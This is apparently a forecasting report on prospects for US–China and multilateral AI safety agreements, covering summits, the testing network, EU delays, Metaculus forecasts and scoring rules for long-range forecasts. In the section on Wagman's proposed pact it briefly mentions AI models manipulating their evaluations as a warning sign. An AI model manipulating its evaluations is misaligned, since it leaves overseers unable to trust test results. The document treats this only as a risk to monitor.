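The negotiators seem to have protected the AI talks by keeping chips out of them. In May, Trump mentioned AI guardrails and sales of H200 chips together. By September, the two governments had left export controls out of the New York talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said advanced chips, the "crown jewels of American technology", were not part of the Washington negotiations either, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

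That separation works for a hotline, but a limit on training would be harder to separate from chips. A negotiated threshold on training compute would govern how each country could use its chips, and China would be unlikely to ignore American restrictions on how many it could buy. Distillation raises a similar problem for the testing exchange, because American officials who believe that Chinese firms are copying American models may not want to show Chinese testers how those models behave.

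### A slowdown, regulation and finding someone to call

ABP Live reports that Trump and Xi have both resisted calls from parts of the American technology sector to slow AI development, but Beijing's position is less definite. On 14 September Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about those calls and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao points out that the spokesman was answering Amodei's framing and took no position on any specific way of pacing development. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. China's government could therefore favour some shared safety measures and still reject a slowdown that would preserve the American lead.

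The United States and China regulate AI differently, but nothing shows that this has delayed the talks. The two governments can open a hotline without agreeing on who may inspect a laboratory. The differences would matter more for a shared test, especially one that developers had to run during training. China's Framework 3.0 calls for developers to validate safety at that stage, but it is voluntary.

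Greer told Al Jazeera that most governments have no dedicated AI department, so it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong. That could help explain why the channel took so long to set up. Older channels between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. A new channel would also need information from companies, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement and would do little to reduce competition.

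### Does trust have to come first?

George Chen considered the New York meeting a success because both sides had promised to keep talking, but he said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". On this view, officials should start with easy subjects and leave distillation and AI weapons for later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagrees, at least about the alert system. He argues that both governments need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities to set it up, without first establishing strategic trust.

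Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a safety pact for countries that never come to trust each other. She once chaired the Risk Group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under her proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual jumps in computing power use. When those signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She doesn't want the governments to negotiate a general speed limit for AI or a set of shared values.

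Agreed warning signs of this kind would amount to a shared threshold, step 5 on the scale, and the pauses would go beyond that step. Wagman accepts that each government will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and aims instead to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying becomes the better choice.

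A little algebra shows when that could work. Suppose a government gains *G* from cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if it is caught, and that the chance of being caught is *d*. Complying is the better choice if

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. Hiding a single accident from a hotline probably gains a government little, so a weak check may be enough. But a government that secretly continued training through a pause might believe it was winning the most important technology of the century, and deterring it would require near-certain detection. Wagman's design lowers the gain from cheating, *G*, by making the pauses specific and temporary. Officials who share Amodei's view of a Chinese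 lead would still put *G* very high.

Events in autumn 2026 favour Sun over Chen on the lower steps. Trust probably fell in September after the accusations of copying, yet the two governments agreed to an incident channel that month. Wagman's stronger claim is still untested, because neither a dialogue nor an unfinished hotline requires anyone to hold back.

History partly supports her, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed most of the treaties in the earlier comparison without trusting each other. The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates her warning about detection, because it had no inspections and Moscow secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. The Financial Action Task Force is a closer precedent for a shared standard. The US and China are both members, and they accept common written standards and reviews by other members despite little mutual trust. But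 money laundering is an easier subject, because neither government expects to gain a military advantage by allowing it.

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that arms control is the right model for AI at this stage. He said at the Brookings discussion that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He suggested that talks on standards, principles and guidelines would be more realistic. If he is right, the two governments could agree on how to run a test years before they agree to stop training a model that fails it.

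## Agreements among wider groups of states

The United States and China may need years to agree on a safety test, but other governments don't have to wait for them. A group that leaves out one or both avoids the hardest negotiation, but also excludes much of the technology. The two countries together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

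Since 2023, several groups of states working on AI safety have issued many declarations but very little that a tester could use. A usable standard is precise enough that two testers applying it independently to the same model would reach the same verdict. The last column of the table uses the scale that runs from official talks (step 1) to a treaty in force with verification (step 7).

| Route | US included? | China included? | Most concrete result | Step |
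|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Yes, but refused to sign in 2025 | Yes | Declarations | 2 |
| Paris signatories, November 2026 | No | No | Promise of a common framework | 2 |
| Network of national institutes | Yes | No | Three joint tests, a best-practice document | 4 |
| G7 code of conduct | Yes | No | Voluntary code with company reports | 2 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Yes | Yes | A forum and a scientific body | 1 |
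| European Union | No | No | Compute threshold in law | 5, within one legal order |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was meant to strengthen the science of frontier AI risks and build towards international cooperation. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, and an interim version was presented at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

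France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit and turned it towards investment. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed its closing statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The US and the UK refused. The British government complained that the text "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and neglected harder questions of national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the language on diversity and inclusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh, citing The Times, writes that Washington had also insisted that the statement avoid existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations.

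The statement contained no safety test, so the British and US governments' refusal to endorse it is weak evidence about whether they would accept one. The British complaint suggests that the UK government might have preferred a more specific text.

A year later in New Delhi, the US, the UK and China all endorsed the closing declaration. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations backed it when it came out, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text has since grown to 90 countries and two organisations. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions frontier models. The closest it comes to a standard is the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that countries can "adapt to their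 contexts", rather than a single test they would all share.

The United States and China have endorsed the same text on AI, though they have never issued a bilateral one. The text was easy to endorse because it required so little. In New Delhi, companies separately made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that in the corridors delegates had urgently discussed risks such as loss of control, but that these "didn’t make it to the official outcome".

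The next two summits are in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027 (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026) and in the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Each will almost certainly produce another declaration, so it is more useful to forecast what the declarations will contain.

The Paris declaration of November 2026 came from a smaller meeting outside this series. President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, and said they had all made commitments on independent public evaluation of advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents and developers' responsibility (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). The French presidency specified no sanctions for breaking these commitments, according to Libnanews'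 *International security of the AI* (2026), a minor source. The same article reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which leaves room for a common framework in which each country keeps its own test.

Britain wants to advance international standards during its G20 presidency in 2027. But the G20 includes both the US and China, and the US has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Working through the G20 would therefore give the two countries a veto that a smaller group avoids.

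### The network of national institutes

Government testers have come closer to a usable standard than political leaders have. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, without China. Its mission statement covers shared practices for testing and for interpreting the results (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Shared interpretation matters because a test can't be used to set a safety limit until governments agree which score is too dangerous.

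The network has run three joint exercises. The first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented information missing from the material it was given. Jackson reports that minor differences in method could affect the results. This is a good reason to adopt a common protocol, because two institutes can test the same model and get different results.

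The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in this third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

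The US belongs to the network but is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The other nine members continued testing, so they can evidently develop methods without the US.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has since published a best-practice document on evaluation, which doesn't oblige any government to run a particular test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) presents the document as part of a continuing effort to advance the science.

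The 2024 brief on safety institutes rated a group of like-minded states high on speed. In two years, the group has repeatedly exchanged methods but has not adopted a common test. This is fast compared with treaties but slower than the rating might suggest.

### The G7 code

In October 2023, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework in which these companies can describe how they follow the code. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, but each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds.

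The OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, told a meeting in New Delhi that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to build now. A common framework for reporting incidents is in preparation and could eventually lead to an international response centre, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). At the G7 summit in June 2026, Macron was still urging democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI (WGAU, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026).

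In the Metaculus question *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck (2023) asked how many of the developers that had published safety policies before the Bletchley summit would express an intent to abide by the code before 2025. Fifteen people made forecasts. On 1 January 2025 Metaculus resolved the answer "1" as yes and the answers "4" and "5" as no, which means that one developer had qualified if the numbers were exact counts, or between one and three if they meant "at least".

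Few companies had formally endorsed the code, although it was free to join and carried no penalties. The forecasting question's deadline may explain part of this. The OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025, about five weeks after the deadline, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to take part. A forecaster could therefore have judged the companies' willingness correctly and still lost points because of the date.

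### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations has the widest membership, but its work on AI has the least specific aim. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. Both cover only non-military AI.

At the dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that puts people at the centre (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026)). Governments were still debating global governance at the AI for Good summit that week, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). The dialogue is for discussion and has no mandate to write a test, so the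 lack of one doesn't mean it has failed. The panel could help indirectly if its reports lead governments to accept the same evidence about a danger.

### The European Union's deadlines

The EU is the only group of states that has set legal deadlines for this kind of work, so its delays can be measured. Its AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law.

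In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that date. In October 2025 the first draft, on quality management, was only just going out for public comment. That month the two bodies adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The lawmakers then postponed the high-risk duties as well. In February 2025, HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that the act would apply fully in August 2026. The amending law that delayed the duties came into force in July 2026, days before that deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

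| Task | Original date | Actual or new date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Target: end of 2026 | 20 months, if met |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | July 2025 | 10 weeks |

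Only the last row deals specifically with general-purpose models, including frontier ones. The high-risk standards cover many ordinary systems, and their subjects range from data quality to human oversight, so their delay may overstate how long a single test for frontier models would take.

The code of practice took much less time to agree, partly because it left difficult choices open. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, but lets each company set its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow the code and reach different conclusions about the same model. A group of states that wanted one threshold for all companies would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

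Forecasters can use these dates to make rough adjustments to official plans. The standards bodies originally had about 23 months, and will have taken about 43, or 1.9 times the plan, if they deliver at the end of 2026. Work on the code began at the end of September 2024 and was planned to take seven months. It took a little over nine, or 1.3 times the plan. If the Paris signatories met in Geneva in June 2027 and gave themselves two years to write their common framework, the official date would be mid-2029. Multiplying the two years by 1.3 gives early 2030, and by 1.9 gives early 2031.

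Two cases from one institution are weak evidence for a general rule, and they probably lead us to overestimate how quickly a voluntary group would agree standards. The EU had a law, a budget and permanent standards bodies, and companies needed the standards. Even so, lawmakers postponed the legal deadline when the standards weren't ready. A date that governments have only announced warrants even less confidence.

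### The same threshold without an agreement

Governments may also end up with similar rules without negotiating them. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds this happening for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. South Korea's rules, a framework from a Chinese standards committee and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all single out models trained with about 10²⁶ operations. The article suggests a shared threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations and a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

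These thresholds are less similar than they look, because South Korea combines computation with capability and social impact, the American text is only a discussion draft, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Not all experts want a compute threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with many Chinese and some Western contributors, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed compute threshold.

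Their report also assessed 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of the countries would have to build a national reporting system before they could join an international one.

States can arrive at the same rule without agreeing on it, which makes forecasting questions harder to write. If South Korea and China each choose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for their own reasons, they have not agreed on a standard. If South Korea announces that it is adopting China's definition, that is closer to a shared standard, even without a negotiation. Copying another government's rule could be the fastest route to a shared standard, but a question that requires a jointly signed text would not count it.

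### A new organisation with three G7 members

Metaculus asks whether a new international organisation focused on AI safety will be established before 2029 with at least three G7 countries taking part. The US doesn't have to be one of them.

| Date of the page | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 46% | 34 |
| October 2025 | 40% | 44 |
| June 2026 | 49% | 90 |
| July 2026 | 35% | 86 |

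The June figure appears in a list on Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*, and the July figure appears on the question's own page, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. The July page has fewer forecasters, so its forecast may be older than the page's date suggests. The difference between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that confidence collapsed within six weeks.

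The October figure implies a yearly hazard of about 16%. If only the time left had changed, the 40% would have fallen to about 32% by July 2026, close to the 35% on the page. The July figure is therefore consistent with forecasters not having changed their minds, while the 49% would mean that they had become distinctly more optimistic.

The page lists possible American opposition to safety agreements as a factor making the organisation less likely, and American opposition to international oversight as a factor making it more likely. Both could be true, because American opposition makes a broad body harder to create and gives other G7 members a reason to create their own. Alternatively, one of the factors may be mislabelled.

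In the June list, 31 forecasters also give a 12% chance of a US–China AI treaty before 2030. That implies a hazard of under 4% a year, against 18% to 26% for the new organisation, which makes the organisation five to seven times as likely in any given year. The difference is partly because the organisation doesn't need the US and China to agree with each other, and partly because it can open an office without adopting any test.

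### The Red Lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines had the most ambitious timetable. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to have these limits in operation and robustly enforced by then.

By early December 2026, governments had not come close to agreeing on red lines for AI. The Paris declaration promised a framework for evaluating models but prohibited nothing. The American and Chinese position on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons resembles a red line, but it dates from 2024, before the call for red lines, and includes no way to verify compliance. The EU enforces prohibitions, such as its ban on social scoring, but these also predate the call and apply only in its own market.

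The deadline in the call was a demand for working enforcement within 15 months of launch. It would have made a poor forecast, since even the fastest of the six earlier agreements took 3.6 years just to enter into force.

### How much sooner?

A group without the US or China will probably adopt a shared test first. A yearly chance of 10% to 15% seems reasonable for at least two governments, counting the EU as one, adopting the same named test. The chance should be higher than the 4.8% base rate for treaties, because testers can adopt a protocol without ratification and nine members of the network already work together, but lower than the 18% or more for a new organisation, because agreeing on a test is harder than creating an organisation. If the yearly chance stays constant within that range, the median date for adoption falls between mid-2031 and late 2033.

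The bilateral US–China test in the Manifold question has a 5% chance of being met by the end of 2027. If that rate stayed constant, the median date would be about 2041. Agreements that leave out one or both powers are therefore expected roughly seven to ten years earlier, though part of the difference comes from Manifold's stricter criteria.

The earlier standard would cover less. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in New Delhi that smaller states can't dictate the rules for AI systems that come from elsewhere. But they have some influence through their markets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice without any agreement from Washington, though Meta refused. A test written by the network's members could reach American developers in the same way, and it would give Washington and Beijing a draft to start from. Beijing might well object to adopting a test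 it had no part in writing.

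## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check whether 2032 or 2041 was a good median date. But each deadline on a date ladder ends in a yes or a no, and a scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Researchers can use these scores to start comparing forecasters before any agreement arrives, though the comparison takes much longer than one would expect from the number of deadlines.

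### One deadline

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, they are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2 \qquad \text{Log} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } o=1\\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if } o=0 \end{cases}$$

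A forecaster who gave a 35% chance of an agreement before 2030 gets a Brier score of 0.12 if none comes and 0.42 if one does. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is *b* but reports *p*. Their expected Brier score is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

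The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability *p*, so the penalty is lowest when *p* = *b*. Simpler rules can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, anyone who thought an agreement less than 50% likely would do best by reporting 0%, and a panel of treaty sceptics would all give the same answer even if their beliefs differed.

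The two scores differ most for unlikely events. If the US and China signed a treaty next year, forecasters who had said 1% and 5% would get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.90, but log penalties of 4.6 and 3.0. Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to reward accuracy on probabilities below 10% and above 90%. A forecast of 0% would risk an infinite penalty, so the site only accepts yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

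### A whole ladder

For a ladder, the usual choice is the ranked probability score. The deadlines divide the future into *r* ordered periods, and the score compares the forecast with the outcome at each of the *r* − 1 boundaries. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), a study of esports forecasts, gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{i=1}^{r-1}(P_i-O_i)^2$$

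where *P*ᵢ is the probability that the event happens by deadline *i* and *O*ᵢ is 1 if it did. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes this as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. A ladder already consists of cumulative probabilities, so its ranked probability score is simply the average of the Brier scores on its rungs. With one deadline it is the ordinary Brier score.

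Take two ladders for agreement before 2030, 2035 and 2040: A says 35%, 58% and 70%, and B says 20%, 30% and 37%. The figures come from the Metaculus questions on signing and joining a treaty, but here they stand for two people forecasting the same agreement. If it comes in 2032, the first rung ends as no and the other two as yes. The summed squared errors are

$$A:\ 0.35^2+0.42^2+0.30^2 \approx 0.39 \qquad B:\ 0.20^2+0.70^2+0.63^2 \approx 0.93$$

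Dividing by three gives ranked probability scores of 0.13 and 0.31. The table shows every possible outcome. The log penalty uses the probability each person gave to the period in which the agreement came, such as 58 − 35 = 23% for A in the early 2030s.

| Agreement comes | Squared errors, A | Squared errors, B | Log penalty, A | Log penalty, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.69 | 1.53 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
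| 2030–2034 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 2.30 |
| 2035–2039 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 2.66 |
| Not by 2040 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

The two scores produce different winners in the third row. If the agreement comes in 2037, B does slightly better on squared error because B was more doubtful about the first two deadlines. A does better on the log penalty because A gave 12% to the late 2030s, while B gave 7%. Both results are valid, but an organiser who chose the score after seeing the outcome could pick the winner.

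The organiser also has to decide which day's forecast counts. By October 2025 the signing ladder on Metaculus, the source of A's figures, had fallen to 26%, 40% and 50%. If states sign an agreement in 2032, the October forecasts score 0.68 instead of 0.39. If they sign none by 2040, the October forecasts score 0.48 instead of 0.95. Metaculus avoids the choice by averaging each person's score over the life of the question. This rewards people for keeping their forecasts up to date, so the average partly measures how often they revisit the question.

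### How much one outcome reveals

If no agreement comes before 2030, A's squared error on that rung will be 0.12 and B's 0.04. A penalty three times as large looks like a clear defeat. But B gave this outcome 80% and A gave it 65%, so it favours B by only

$$\frac{0.80}{0.65} \approx 1.2 \text{ to } 1$$

Someone who had thought A and B equally credible should move to about 55% for B. Five more years without agreement would raise the ratio to 0.70/0.42, or 1.7 to 1, and no agreement by 2040 would raise it to 2.1 to 1. An agreement in 2032 would favour A by 2.3 to 1. So even in 2040, that person might be only about 70% sure which forecaster was better. The three rungs together provide little more evidence than one, because they all follow from a single date.

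Many similar questions would help, but it would take a lot of them. If events really happen at B's rate, each separate question on which B says 20% and A says 35% shifts the logarithm of the odds towards B by an average of

$$0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.35}+0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.65} \approx 0.054$$

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 means shifting the log odds by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 55 questions. That count assumes the questions are independent, but any two questions about Washington and Beijing are related.

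The rung that has already resolved is even less informative. Both Metaculus ladders gave about 1% to a treaty before 2025, and none came. Each gets a Brier score of 0.0001, so the outcome doesn't show which was better. Even against a forecast of 10%, the likelihood ratio in their favor would be only 1.1 to 1. The first rung of the party question covered less than ten months, and hardly anyone expected a treaty in that time.

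Metaculus nevertheless shows a "baseline score" of 98.2 for the community on that rung. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a certain, correct forecast scores 100, so 98.2 means the community gave "no" a probability of nearly 99%. The score is high because the question was easy. The community's "peer score", which compares it with the other forecasts on the question, was only 1.0.

### Dates, and events that haven't happened

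Many people state a date instead of a ladder. The standard penalty for this is pinball loss, also called quantile loss. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, define it for a stated date *x*, an actual date *t* and a probability level α as

$$\alpha\,\max(t-x,\,0)+(1-\alpha)\,\max(x-t,\,0)$$

The first term applies when the stated date is too early and the second when it is too late.

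For a median, α is 0.5 and the penalty is half the gap in years. Ladder A reaches 50% in about April 2033, so an agreement in mid-2032 would give it a penalty of 0.4. If Ladder B had extended to a median of 2051, its penalty would be 9.3. For a 25% date, the penalty is 0.75 for each year the date is too late and 0.25 for each year it is too early, because such a date should usually come before the event.

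Respondents need to know which date the organiser wants. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommends telling them in advance either how they will be scored or which statistic to report, since absolute error suits a median and squared error suits an average. If agreement has a constant hazard of 5% a year from the end of 2026, the median date is late 2040, the average is the end of 2046, and the single most likely year is 2027. A survey that asks for a "best guess" could get any of these three answers from people who hold the same forecast.

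Until the event happens, *t* is unknown, so Taggart and colleagues choose a cut-off and replace any later date, forecast or actual, with the cut-off. If the cut-off is the start of 2030 and there is no agreement by then, both medians become 2030 and both forecasts score zero. If the cut-off is 2040 and there is still no agreement, forecast A loses 3.4 and forecast B loses nothing. A forecast of 2090 would also lose nothing, so median dates take longer to judge than ladders.

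If a forecaster gives a probability *F*(*s*) for every date *s*, the same method adds up the Brier scores on all of them until the cut-off τ:

$$\int_0^{\tau}\left(\mathbb{1}\{s\ge t\}-F(s)\right)^2\,ds$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. This formula needs no probabilities beyond the cut-off, so it also works for someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the US and China never agree. An average date can't be soundly scored this way, because two people could give identical probabilities up to 2040 and very different ones afterwards. Their averages would differ, but no evidence before 2040 could show whose forecast was better. For anyone who thinks the event may never happen, the average is infinite.

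Scoring only the agreements that have been concluded, and leaving the others for later, is misleading. Taggart and colleagues show why with 10,000 simulated product failures. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those cases alone, a forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early scored 0.24, while a well-calibrated forecaster with the same information scored 0.32 (lower is better). Over all 10,000 cases, the well-calibrated forecaster did better, with 0.50 against 0.58. Similarly, if organisers scored only the treaties that governments had signed by 2030, the forecaster who predicted the earliest signing dates would probably win.

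Observation may also end at different times for different questions, for example when a platform closes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this with weights based on how long observation usually lasts. The weights must be the same for every forecaster, because weights that depend on the forecasts can reverse the ranking. The adjustment also assumes that, among comparable questions, when observation ends is unrelated to when the event happens. That assumption would fail if an organiser dropped the treaty question because talks had collapsed.

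### Nearer questions

Questions that resolve within a year or two can supply evidence sooner, if their answers bear on the agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on a bigger disagreement, about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. It brought together 22 people from two groups, one that put the chance at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would be expected to change their beliefs the most.

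Forecasters can do the same search for treaties. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a US–China agreement by 2035 and considers three nearer events. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Chance if there will be an agreement | Chance if there won't | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments hold another AI meeting by mid-2027 | 95% | 85% | 32% | 13% |
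| Their testers publish one joint test by the end of 2027 | 40% | 15% | 53% | 23% |
| The Council of Europe's AI convention gets its five ratifications by the end of 2027 | 60% | 55% | 32% | 28% |

The first result is 0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85), and the others are calculated the same way. A meeting is so likely in either case that holding it hardly changes the forecast, though a cancellation would change it much more. The joint test, which is the event closest to the agreement, moves the forecast by about 10 points on average, compared with 4 for the meeting and 2 for the ratifications.

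The ratification question would show how long governments take to go from signing an AI treaty to being bound by it, though it offers little evidence about Washington and Beijing. That delay accounts for much of the difference between a signing forecast and a membership forecast.

Good forecasts on these questions would show that the forecaster understands the diplomacy of 2027. The middle columns of the table would still rest on judgement, because only a series of earlier agreements could show how often a joint test leads to a treaty.

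### Who decides the outcome

All these scores assume that people agree on what happened, but the ranking of the forecasters could depend on how a judge reads one sentence. For example, both presidents might "commit to common testing" in a 2029 communiqué that names no test. If the judge counts this as an agreement, A beats B by 0.69 to 1.53 over the whole ladder. If the judge rejects it, B is ahead on the 2030 rung.

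Judging errors matter most when the event is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a real agreement by a deadline and, failing that, a 10% chance that the judge accepts a text that falls short. The chance that the question resolves yes is then 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%. A forecaster who estimated the chance of an agreement correctly but ignored judging errors would say 5%, which is too low by a factor of almost three. The traders who kept Polymarket's price for a US–China AI channel near 6 cents in May 2026 may have lost in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, complains that prediction platforms constantly catch people out with their resolution criteria.

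Annulling unclear cases changes the question to how likely a yes is, given a clear outcome. Suppose a clear yes has a 10% chance, an unclear text 20% and a clear no 70%. The right forecast is 10% if unclear texts count as no, 30% if they count as yes, and 12.5% (10/80) if the organiser annuls them. Forecasters therefore need to know the rule before they answer.

Criteria can also change while a question is open. If a question runs until 2040, cases its writers didn't foresee will probably arise, such as companies in both countries adopting a common test with their governments' approval. An organiser can fairly clarify the text, but the clarification should apply only to forecasts made after it is published, so that people don't lose points for having read the original correctly.

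A panel of judges agreed in advance seems better than a single administrator for a question this vague and long-running. The panel should have an odd number of members and named reserves, since not all of the members will still be available in 2040. Useful members would include a treaty lawyer, someone who has run model evaluations and someone who reads Chinese official texts in the original. No member should have a forecast or a bet on the question. They would vote yes or no on each written condition and publish their reasons.

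The panel could also rule on some real texts before forecasters begin. It could decide, for example, whether the 2024 statements on nuclear weapons would have counted, and whether the Paris declaration of November 2026 would have counted had the US and China signed it. Forecasters would learn more from a few published rulings like these than from another page of definitions. The panel should also wait some weeks after each deadline before ruling, because texts can come out late. In September 2026, China published its account of the summit a day after the American one.

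If a panel decides the outcome, forecasters have to predict how its members will vote, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey. This problem is smaller if the judges decide whether a text names a test than if they decide whether governance has become "coherent", and it is larger with a single judge. One question in the institute's 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, but part of that gap could come from different expectations about what Bostrom will say.

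### How accurate experts and superforecasters have been

That tournament provides the best available record of long-range forecasts about AI and global risks. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its accuracy report in September 2025. Those 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI, so they are only loosely related to whether states will reach a safety agreement.

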